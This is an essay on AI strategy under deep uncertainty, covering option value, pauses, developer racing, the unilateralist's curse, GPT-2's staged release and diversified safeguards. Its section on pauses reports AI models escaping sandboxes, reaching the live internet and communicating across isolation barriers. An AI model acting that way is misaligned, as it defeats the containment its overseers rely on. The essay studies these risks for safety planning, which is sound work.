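What people who reject the argument should do depends on which premise they reject. If they think bracketing can supply impartial reasons, they should probably favour work with clear near-term benefits. If they think a best guess about total consequences is always justified, they should include even strange considerations, such as aliens and simulations, in that guess. If they accept the first two premises but think the third does not apply to saving resources until more is known, they should save resources rather than spend them on most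 current projects.

The invented team can see how fragile a verdict is by applying the maximality rule to its four scenarios, treating each as one of the probabilities it cannot choose between. Sharing the method with conditions is better than doing nothing, because it prevents 30, 22, 12 or 4 catastrophes per million futures, depending on the scenario. Publishing is not better than doing nothing, and neither is sharing without conditions, which does net harm in the last scenario.

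This does not make sharing with conditions better than publishing, which prevents 60 catastrophes in the first scenario. DiGiovanni points out that an option can be better than doing nothing and still be incomparable with options that are not better than doing nothing. The team can therefore use the rule only to reject inaction.

If the team then admits that effects it has not thought of could add or remove up to 10 catastrophes in each scenario, the result in the last scenario ranges from −6 to +14, and the case against inaction disappears too. On Vinding's measure, sharing with conditions still scores 17/23, or about 0.74, against doing nothing. The measure assumes that the unknown effects are as likely to help as to harm, or at least that their range is centred on zero, which DiGiovanni denies.

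Even if the team decides that it has no impartial reason for any of its options, it would still have reason to tell developers honestly when the method fails and to keep its promises to them. If a hospital were about to use a model that ignores instructions, the team could offer its method to protect the patients, without claiming to know how that would affect the rest of the future.

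## Waiting, keeping options open and paying for more research

People who cannot tell which action is best can sometimes put off the choice. *Option value* is the benefit people get from keeping a choice open until they know more. Deep South Challenge's *Decision-making in our uncertain world* (2023), a guide to planning for climate change, defines an option as a right to take an action without an obligation to take it.

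Option value matters most when an action is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that irreversible commitments of resources may call for more caution than other risks do.

Once the hypothetical team publishes its training method, anyone can copy it, and the team cannot take it back. If the team shares the method privately, it can still publish next year. The table of four scenarios leaves out this advantage, because it treats the team's first choice as final.

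Suppose the team thinks the four scenarios are equally likely, shares the method privately, and later learns which scenario it is in. It would then publish only in the first, where publishing prevents 60 catastrophes per million futures, compared with 39 for private sharing. The option to publish later therefore raises the average number of catastrophes prevented per million futures from 17.5 to 22.75, a gain of 5.25.

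This assumes that publishing later works as well as publishing now. Private sharing is also only partly reversible, since the team can stop sharing the method with new developers but can't take it back from those who already have it.

The team could write down in advance what would change its mind. Deep South Challenge calls this a dynamic adaptive plan, in which planners choose the next step from predefined actions as new information arrives. The team might plan to share privately now, publish if a study finds that speeding up AI does little harm, and stop recruiting new developers if the first ones start taking more risks.

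### Two objections to waiting

Waiting also closes off options. While the team waits, another group may publish a similar method without any warnings about when it fails. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket hovering in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time or coast through space for even longer, but it can't hover for long before it runs out of fuel.

How much benefit the team loses by waiting can determine whether it should share the method before or after its research. If research were instant and free, the team would do best to learn the scenario first, because it could then avoid the slight harm that private sharing does in the last one. The average would be 23.75. Suppose instead that the research takes a year, and that the delay reduces the benefit of whatever the team does afterwards by 10%. Doing nothing for a year then gives an average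 of 21.4, while sharing privately during the research gives 22.2. Doing nothing first is better only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 5%.

The other objection is that the person who creates an option may not be the one who uses it. In the October 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested developing policies that would let society either centralise or disperse power over AI, depending on which danger later looked bigger. Karnofsky called option value "kind of a bad concept" in policy because a government may misuse its options.

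Having an option rarely hurts the people who hold it, because they can decline to use it, but an option held by someone else can do net harm. Suppose a law lets a government halt the training of AI models. The law prevents 40 catastrophes per million futures if the government uses this power well, and causes 60 if the government uses it to cripple companies it dislikes. The law then has a positive expected value only if the chance of good use is above 60%.

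### Stopping AI to gain time

The most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is to stop developing more powerful AI. Wei Dai thinks humanity clearly should not attempt the transition to advanced AI now. He partly accepts DiGiovanni's worry about outcomes that nobody has thought of, but argues that it applies least to stopping. A world without new AI would change less radically, so its future would be easier to predict and steer. People could then search patiently for crucial considerations and attempt the transition only once they seemed to have found the most important ones. Dai says he is unsure.

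Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Dai's argument depends on comparing a world that has already stopped with one that has not. Getting AI companies and governments to stop, and keeping them stopped, would itself be a radical change. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several of them would destroy options:

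- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, which makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- A pause may build up a hardware overhang. In an extreme case, it might last until people could run dangerous models on home computers, and nobody could control them.
- The institutions that enforce a pause may push society in a totalitarian direction.
- A brief moratorium may turn into a permanent ban.

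Bostrom illustrates the last danger with a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but decides "not today" each time the moment comes. Decision-makers could likewise postpone the launch each time a new date arrives.

One defender of a pause answered that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The same person thought a pause might have been too early in 2023 but probably would not be in 2026. The reply addresses the worry about timing better than the worry about permanence, because if ending the pause required global agreement, a few countries could keep it in place.

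The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company's pause ends when a rival catches up, while a government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that rejects superintelligence altogether. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. The leading company's pause is the least likely to become permanent, but it is also the shortest. Bostrom puts the current lead at only a few months, which may be enough to test a model but is far too short for the patient search Dai has in mind.

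Stopping also might not make the choice easier to judge. A more predictable future could still be worse, and Bostrom's calculation for people alive today includes deaths during a delay.

### Why competitors may refuse to wait

Each developer may refuse to wait alone, even if all would be better off waiting. In ordinary investment theory, a company with an uncertain, irreversible project has a reason to wait, because waiting may save it from an expensive mistake. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two rivals for whom this reason disappears. If one deploys AGI and causes a catastrophe, the other suffers too, so neither can protect itself by holding back alone.

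Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, p the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, and I the cost of deploying. If the loser gets nothing, the two choices are worth:

- Deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D

The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

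Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 80%, V is 20, D is 100 and I is 10. Deploying first is worth 16 − 20 − 10, or −14, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −20. Each company therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off at 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the *suicide region*. Here it runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. If D rises to 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either company.

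A company hurries more if it believes its rival is careless. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −30, and the advantage of going first rises from 6 to 16.

These results follow from the assumption that if one company waits, its rival will deploy instead. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of going first. The two models therefore suggest that agreements to wait are easier to reach early, whereas Bostrom expects a pause to improve safety most when it comes late. Companies might do best to agree early on a pause that starts later, if they can check that everyone keeps the agreement.

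Tan also proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause, or giving the loser part of the prize. If the loser received 20% of V in the example, going first would be worth −17.2 and letting the rival go first would be worth −16.8, so waiting would be slightly better.

Karnofsky doubts that most developers are caught in such a trap. He thinks many don't believe in the risks or care about them, and so would not slow down even if everyone else did. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious staff. If he is right, an agreement that solved Tan's problem would still leave out the developers who most need to join it.

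### Pauses in practice

Two pauses at OpenAI show how quickly a company can stop and restart training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

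The second pause followed another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them.

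OpenAI could easily reverse these pauses because it had imposed them itself, so they are little evidence of whether countries could lift a global ban. They were also short and addressed the narrow question of whether OpenAI could contain its agents. Eleven days was enough to find and repair some software flaws, but perhaps not all of them. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, reported on 22 October that they had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

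A company can also reverse a promise to pause. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model would predict this, because a company without a lead expects its rival to deploy first. The change kept Anthropic's options open, but those who had counted on the company to stop no longer could. A pause that is easy to end is less likely to become permanent, but competitors and regulators have less reason to rely on it.

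### The price of an answer

Waiting helps only if the team learns something that changes what it does. The *value of information* is how much the expected result improves if the team learns something before choosing, and it is the most the team should give up to learn it.

Suppose first that the team can only publish or do nothing, and that the four scenarios are equally likely. Publishing would cause an average of 10 more catastrophes per million futures than doing nothing, so the team would do nothing. If it knew the scenario, it would publish in the first two, preventing 60 or 10 catastrophes per million futures, and do nothing in the last two. Knowing the scenario would therefore prevent an average of 70/4, or 17.5, catastrophes per million futures.

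Knowing the scenario is worth much less when the team can share privately. Without any research, the team would share privately, which prevents an average of 17.5 catastrophes. If it knew the scenario, it would publish in the first, share privately in the second and third, and do nothing in the fourth. These choices prevent 60, 14, 21 and 0 catastrophes, an average of 23.75. Knowing the scenario prevents only 6.25 more on average, because private sharing is already the best choice, or close to it, in three of the four scenarios.

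The team can use the same arithmetic to choose what to study. Its scenarios combine two unknowns, the value of a month and the share of the benefit that extra risk-taking cancels. Learning only the value of a month is worth 4.25, because the team would publish if the value turned out to be low. Learning the share cancelled is worth nothing unless the team also learns the value of a month, because on its own it wouldn't change the team's decision to share privately.

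### Why imperfect research is worth less

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study reports whether the value of a month is high or low and is right 80% of the time, and the team can only publish or do nothing. Publishing averages +35 when the value is low and −55 when it is high. After a report of "low", the team would publish, with an expected result of 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 55, or 17. After a report of "high", it would do nothing. Each report is equally likely, so the study is worth 8.5, less than half the value of a perfect one. If it were right less than about 61% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a report of "low" would not justify publishing.

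If the team can share privately, even the study that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the team's choice. After a report of "low", publishing has an expected result of 17, while private sharing has one of 22.9. The study could change the choice only if it were right more than about 88% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, it would be worth about 2.5.

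Bostrom applies similar reasoning to tests of a finished AI system. In one of his models, the risk of catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely at first. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. Before any safety work had lowered the risk, passing a test would reduce the expected risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%.

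Such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at telling moderately risky ones apart. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass barely helps distinguish them. In Bostrom's model, the best plan is to set no launch date, launch early if the system keeps passing, and continue working if it keeps failing. He adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. For example, a company that has already promised investors a launch date may not change its plans, even if it learns a great deal from a test.

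### The case for macrostrategy

*Macrostrategy* is research on how present actions affect humanity's long-run prospects. Its questions include whether faster computer chips make the world safer and which dangerous technology people should develop first. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom argued that people who suspect they are missing crucial considerations should avoid hasty, irrevocable actions, pay for more analysis, and improve civilisation's ability to deliberate wisely.

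One reason to pay for more research is that many people can use the same answer. If knowing the scenario is worth 6.25 fewer catastrophes per million futures to one team, and a hundred separate teams face the same choice, the total could be as high as 625 fewer per million, but a wrong answer would spread just as widely.

Researchers have reached many tentative verdicts. In 2014, Bostrom favoured slower progress in computer hardware and nanotechnology, and a lead of many years for whichever project builds advanced AI first. He found it very hard to say whether economic growth was good or bad. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), he judged that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would substantially reduce existential risk, even if speeding up AI were harmful in itself. He reasoned that the safety field was much smaller. If, say,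 it had 100 people and AI development had 10,000, the additions would double the safety field and enlarge AI development by 1%.

There is less evidence that such findings changed what people did. Macrostrategy probably helped move money and people towards AI safety. Open Philanthropy held the conversation as part of its investigation of global catastrophic risks, two years before its grant to OpenAI. But critics blame that grant for speeding up AI, so macrostrategy may not have improved the decision even if it influenced it.

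To test macrostrategy research fairly, evaluators would look for cases in which a funder recorded its plan, read a macrostrategy finding and then changed the plan. Several years later, they could check whether the reasons for the change still looked sound. Without such records, we can count the field's ideas but can't measure the value of its information.

### Whether more thinking leads to better choices

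Past findings may mainly show how many more reversals to expect. Bostrom's 2014 example was whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so people should fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, so they should not. If irresponsible people will otherwise develop it, responsible people should fund it after all. If the responsible people are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. Yet serious preparation may begin only when a large project does, which favours starting at once. But superintelligence could protect against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not protect against superintelligence, so superintelligence should come first and people should oppose funding nanotechnology. However, open opposition may alienate the scientists whose help they need.

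Someone who stopped after any of these steps would have had a reason to do the opposite of what the next step recommends. This casts doubt on Dai's plan to wait until people seem to have found the most important considerations, because they may have no way to tell when they have. Some research could still be useful, because the steps also identify facts worth checking, such as who is ahead.

DiGiovanni makes a stronger objection to a common plan for dealing with uncertainty, which is to choose a serious danger, research its causes thoroughly, and then take the action that looks best, adjusting it as evidence arrives. He argues that this does not solve the problem of unawareness, because the considerations people discover are a biased selection, so more thinking might not lead to a better action.

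Suppose that 100 equally important considerations bear on a project, half in favour and half against, but researchers notice the favourable ones three times as easily. After they have found 20, the count will be about 15 to 5 in favour. They will be more confident in the project than when they started, even though the full set of considerations is evenly balanced. Paying critics to look for considerations on the other side would reduce this bias, but only if the researchers knew which side it favoured.

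The same worry applies to the value of research. The team could estimate the value of its study because it had listed the scenarios and given them probabilities. Nobody can list all the possible findings of macrostrategy research, so any estimate of its value is much less reliable. The collection *Quotes* points to discussions of the downside risks of building capacity, preserving option value or aiming for a wiser future. Better deliberation would help people with bad aims too, unless it also improved their aims.

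AI might make this research much faster. Karnofsky hopes that AI systems of roughly human ability will improve risk assessment as well as alignment research. If so, people should now prioritize the questions they must answer before such systems exist, such as how far to trust them, and leave some of the rest for later. But macrostrategy gives little feedback compared with programming, where running the code can expose errors, so a mistaken argument about the next million years may look convincing indefinitely. Dai's warning about relying on AI systems before they are good at philosophy therefore applies especially here.

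Research may also finish too late to affect the decision. Suppose a question takes five years to settle, and there is a 60% chance that AI developers will make the decision it concerns before then. The answer is then worth at most 40% of what it would be worth if we had it today. This favours small, quick studies tied to a particular choice over attempts to map the whole long-run future, unless a pause gives researchers more time.

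The team's first such study would estimate the value of a month. The team can share its method privately while the study runs, but it should decide beforehand which result would lead it to publish. If no likely result would lead it to publish, it should spend the money on something else.

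## Acting alone when others disagree: the unilateralist's curse

The team can keep its method private only if everyone else who knows about it does the same. Suppose four other groups have found the same method. All five want to do good, and each can publish without asking the rest. If publishing does more harm than good, a single group that believes otherwise can cause the harm by publishing.

When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful acts happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

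### A model of the curse

Suppose an act has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead with a harmful act is

1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time.

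| Independent actors | Harmful act happens if anyone can act alone | Harmful act happens if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 15 | 92.5% | Under 0.1% |

If the four scenarios in the invented case are equally likely, publishing causes an average of 10 more catastrophes per million futures than it prevents. If each group's estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the chance that at least one of the five groups publishes is again 58%.

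No actor in this model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Adding actors brings the average estimate closer to the truth, but it pushes the highest estimate further above it. Errors are much less likely to prevent a good act than to cause a bad one. If V is +1, the act fails to happen only if all five actors are too pessimistic, which has a probability of about 0.01%.

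### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They can do this in several ways.

*Sharing estimates* lets the actors decide together. If five actors average their estimates of an act worth −1, the average has only about a 1% chance of being above zero. But the actors may not know about one another, and if they disagree about whether to spread dangerous information, sharing the details may itself cause the harm.

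*Discounting one's own view* works without any communication. A careful bidder in an auction bids less than her own estimate, because if she wins, everyone else thought the item was worth less. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. Someone with a favourable impression should be 75% confident that the act is good. If two equally well-informed colleagues have independently rejected it, their confidence should fall to 25%.

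Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how high an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, assuming that the true values of possible acts vary as widely as the errors. Two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should wait for one above 1. For an act worth −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50% to 9%. However, the four would also miss an act worth +1 about 6% of the time.

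*Deferring* means letting a group or institution decide while keeping one's own opinion. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than others, but a majority vote is less exposed to one person's mistakes. People who cannot hold a vote can try to predict the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

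### Objections to the model and the principle

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse assumes people act on their own impressions without asking why nobody else has acted. In one of its examples, 15 people each form an impression of whether a paper is harmful, and each impression is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time.

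It would be unstable for everyone to stay silent, because silence would then reveal nothing about what the others think, and each person would again have a reason to publish. The essay proposes that people with favourable impressions publish at random, about 15% of the time in this example. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. Talking helps much more than reasoning alone, since a majority vote makes either mistake less than 2% of the time.

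The model also assumes that errors are independent. If 15 actors belong to three groups, and everyone in a group relies on the same source, there are only three independent judgements, and the chance that someone commits the harmful act falls from 92.5% to 40%. But shared sources also make colleagues' disapproval weaker evidence. If the two colleagues who rejected the act both relied on the same report, their rejections count as one, and the chance that the act is good is 50% rather than 25%.

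When anyone can veto an act, the bias is instead toward inaction. If an act worth +1 needs the consent of five people, at least one of them blocks it 58% of the time. Sharing the team's method privately prevents an average of 17.5 catastrophes per million futures. If any of five team members could veto it, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 10, at least one of them would block it about 18% of the time. A group that drops every project someone objects to therefore replaces one bias with another. The principle of conformity also applies to vetoes, so a person about to block something should consider that they may be the most pessimistic.

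Conformity can also silence justified warnings. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have stopped him. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest counting outsiders, such as the American public, who might have voted for the leak. They also note that the principle could help powerful groups, even criminal ones, coordinate.

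*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the costs. It mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor whose colleagues rejected his advice to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateralism may have done more good than harm so far, but add that people may remember its successes better than its failures. They also suggest that other pressures made people in the past too obedient, and that the curse partly offset this. If those pressures are still strong among AI researchers, more conformity could make things worse.

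Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. The curse matters most where nobody checks the decision afterwards. Armstrong lists rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies as examples, and thinks future AI falls into all three.

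### Releasing a model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a *staged release*, in which a developer publishes larger models step by step while watching for misuse. OpenAI published the full model in November.

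OpenAI did not know how soon other people might release a similar model. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took a similarly gradual approach with their own model. Connor Leahy, the student who had copied GPT-2, planned to release his copy on 1 July and publicly asked for arguments against doing so. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* recounts that an hour with OpenAI's researchers did not persuade him.

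Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk. He concluded that researchers should learn to respect one another's safety concerns before someone builds something truly dangerous. His copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had published, so his decision mattered mainly as a precedent.

In August, two master's students at Brown University released a replication of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000. They argued that delaying release offered little protection because so many people could replicate the model, and that their copy would help others detect machine-written text.

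The curse explains part of this. Leahy held back but the Brown students went ahead, so the less worried group decided the outcome. But this does not show that the release was a mistake. OpenAI had found minimal evidence of planned misuse by November, although it could not easily observe governments or skilled criminals.

Few people can copy today's most capable models so cheaply. *The Oracle's Gambit (2026)* analyses the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which the developer can release the model to everyone or give it to the defender first. In 150 simulations with different assumptions, giving it to the defender first was best 95% of the time. The curse cannot explain Anthropic's decision about its own model, since other companies could not release it. It could still affect when attackers get similar abilities, because that would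 depend on whichever company with a comparable model was most optimistic about releasing it.

The effect of withholding a model depends on who can find a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model would give it to the other 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders, but also to nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have few alternatives. These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that other plausible inputs can favour either release or restriction.

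Shared rules would give the most optimistic developer less say over what gets released or published. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research (2019)* notes that biotechnology and computer security already have procedures for handling potentially harmful research. *How to design an AI ethics board (2023)* proposes that a company's board review risky releases and publications or commission outside reviews. But one company's board cannot bind its competitors. Solaiman and colleagues recommend better communication between AI developers, because the effect of one decision to publish often depends on what others decide.

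### Warning the public early

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was also a public warning, one that other language model developers could have given. According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers considered OpenAI's claims overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

The curse partly fits this case, because the warning came from a developer more worried than many of its peers. But if the critics were right about OpenAI's motives, self-interest explains the warning better than an honest misjudgement does. The warning may also have been right but early. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and is now at Anthropic. Clark compares forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

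The warning also created an attention hazard. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse online and attributed the discussions to media attention. These people showed little technical skill, and the discussions had declined by mid-May.

In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark advises campaigning for a few ideas that would be good in any future, because governments rarely give up powers. In *Import AI 410*, he observes that many people enter AI policy because they believe AI could end the world. Campaigners are therefore probably more worried than the average expert, and they should discount their own views most when they demand something hard to reverse. They can discount their views less when they publish an argument, because critics can answer it.

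### Founding a new lab

The unilateralist's curse is a poor fit for Anthropic's founding by former OpenAI staff. The model assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it, but a lab run by careful people may be better than one run by careless people. It also assumes that once one actor has acted, a second changes nothing, but each new lab adds a competitor. And it assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, but founders can gain money and influence.

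Other senior researchers with access to investors could have started a similar company. Carlsmith later judged Anthropic good for the world in expectation, while Ellen criticised its role in speeding up AI, so informed people reached very different estimates. But the curse explains the founding only if others considered starting such a lab and declined because they expected it to do harm. If they lacked money or never had the idea, their inaction is not evidence either way about whether Anthropic was a mistake.

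### Before acting against colleagues' advice

Suppose one member of the team wants to publish the method, and the other four want to keep sharing it privately. She could take these steps:

1. *Find out who else could act.* She should ask whether they considered publishing and rejected it. Someone who never thought about it has not voted against it.
2. *Exchange reasons.* Like Leahy, she can announce her plan, set a date and invite objections. If the details are dangerous, she should show them only to a few people who can keep them secret.
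3. *Count independent judgements.* If all four colleagues rely on the same estimate of the value of a month, they have given her one opinion about it, not four.
4. *Assume that she is the most optimistic.* She should recalculate the effect of publishing on that assumption, and stop if it is no longer positive.
5. *Let a group decide.* The group should include people who would bear the risk. She has the best case for overriding its decision if its members have something to hide, or if silence would hurt people who had no vote.
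6. *Start with what is easiest to undo.* She could first publish a warning about when such methods fail, without explaining how to build one.

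## Testing the actions most often called reliably good

The team could set its training method aside and spend the next year on something people recommend as reliably good, such as protecting AI models from theft or training new safety researchers. Before comparing these actions, it has to decide what "reliably good" means.

### Three meanings of "reliably good"

Some people call an action reliably good if its expected value is positive, and others if it does good in most scenarios. The strictest standard is that the action is better than doing nothing under every reasonable belief. If the team's four scenarios are equally likely, sharing the method privately meets the first two standards but fails the third, while sharing with conditions meets the third.

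An action can do good in most scenarios and still have a negative expected value. For example, if an action prevents 10 catastrophes in each of three scenarios and causes 60 in a fourth, and all four are equally likely, it causes an average of 7.5 more catastrophes than it prevents.

Passing the strict test does not make an action the best choice either, as DiGiovanni points out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training researchers does 5 units of good under one reasonable belief and 10 under another, while campaigning for a law does 80 units of good under the first belief and 50 units of harm under the second. Only training passes the strict test. But neither action is better than the other under both beliefs, so their total consequences rule out doing nothing but give no reason to prefer training to campaigning.

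### The case for ordinary best guesses

DiGiovanni collects objections from several critics who think the strict test asks too much. Nate Soares describes a game in which a player with a gun to their head must name a precise minute. He agrees that the demand is ridiculous, but says the player should still choose as well as they can. Ryan Greenblatt argues that maximising a precise expected value may still be the right standard for people, even though they are not ideal reasoners. Richard Chappell thinks some actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake.

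DiGiovanni answers that a precise number would be arbitrary, not just hard to produce. He also argues that no one can simply see which action has better total consequences, because those consequences are too complex. This reply is convincing about the distant future but weaker for someone who only wants to prevent a disaster in the next few years.

If the critics are right, a positive expected value is enough to justify an action, and one that fails the strict test may be the best available. People would still have to estimate how likely it is to backfire.

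### Policies that many value systems would favour

One way to find reliably good actions is to look for changes that people with different values would all want. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calls this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how the arrival of superintelligence should change that position.

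Suppose three governments give economic equality weights of 1, 4 and 8 out of 10. If superintelligence would give each a reason to raise its weight by 1, they can agree on the direction of change while still disagreeing about how much equality matters. The approach works only if such changes form a pattern across ideologies, because otherwise the analysis could only list a different change for each one.

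Bostrom and colleagues also exclude some patterns. For example, if superintelligence gave two countries more reason to attack each other, "attack each other more" would fit both positions, but neither country would want it as a general policy.

The changes they recommend include more effort on AI safety and better ways to prevent failures of global coordination. The means are more divisive than the goals. They suggest preventing coordination failures by strengthening international institutions, but also possibly by favouring a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world. People who fear concentrated power would reject that path. The approach therefore helps to find goals with outcome robustness, but is less useful for judging whether a particular policy would achieve them.

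### Portfolios whose failures do not coincide

Another way is to combine actions that might each do harm. St Jules (2020) argues in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* that a portfolio can sometimes look good under every plausible worldview even if no single action in it does.

Suppose one grant does 10 units of good if losing control of AI is the main danger, but 4 units of harm if the main danger is a small group seizing power. A second grant does 4 units of harm in the first case and 10 units of good in the second. For someone who cannot say which danger is greater, neither grant passes the strict test. If half a grant has half the effect, splitting the money equally does 3 units of good either way. Any split that gives each grant between 29% and 71% of the money passes.

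The mixture works because the two grants do harm under different beliefs. If both did harm under a third belief, for example because both speed up AI, every mixture of them would too.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) studies the same problem for technical safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same conditions, the chance of all ten failing would still be 10%.

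Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail. RLHF shares almost all its weaknesses with two related methods, one that replaces human raters with AI and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. A better pair is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and *representation engineering*, which alters how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Both clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, in which models learn the wrong lesson from alignment training and behave dangerously in new situations. They call their analysis exploratory, and nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

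By this reasoning, a funder should sometimes prefer a less reliable safeguard. Suppose the existing one fails 10% of the time. Adding another that fails 30% of the time, independently, leaves a 3% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance.

Variety does more to prevent a disaster, which one working safeguard may be enough to stop, than to prevent side effects. One harmful project can do damage however well the others go. If each of six projects independently has a 10% chance of backfiring, there is a 47% chance that at least one does.

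### Protecting model weights from theft

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Aschenbrenner urged American companies to protect their weights, and Wiblin thought security research was more likely than not to do good over the next few decades.

The strongest objection to securing model weights is that it protects whoever owns them, including a company or government that plans to seize power. It may also provoke rivals, since a government that cannot steal a model might attack the data centre that runs it.

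One of DiGiovanni's examples shows how such a side effect could reverse the result for AI control. In it, control work makes a future under rogue AI 0.2 percentage points less likely. If all of that probability goes to benevolent human futures, the effect is +0.0010 on his scale. If four-fifths of it goes instead to other outcomes with slightly negative value, the effect is −0.0003.

Defenders of security can reply that theft is a poor way to spread power, since it favours governments and criminals with skilled hackers. Security also helps prevent sabotage, and Karnofsky considers this protection useful even if only a few companies achieve it.

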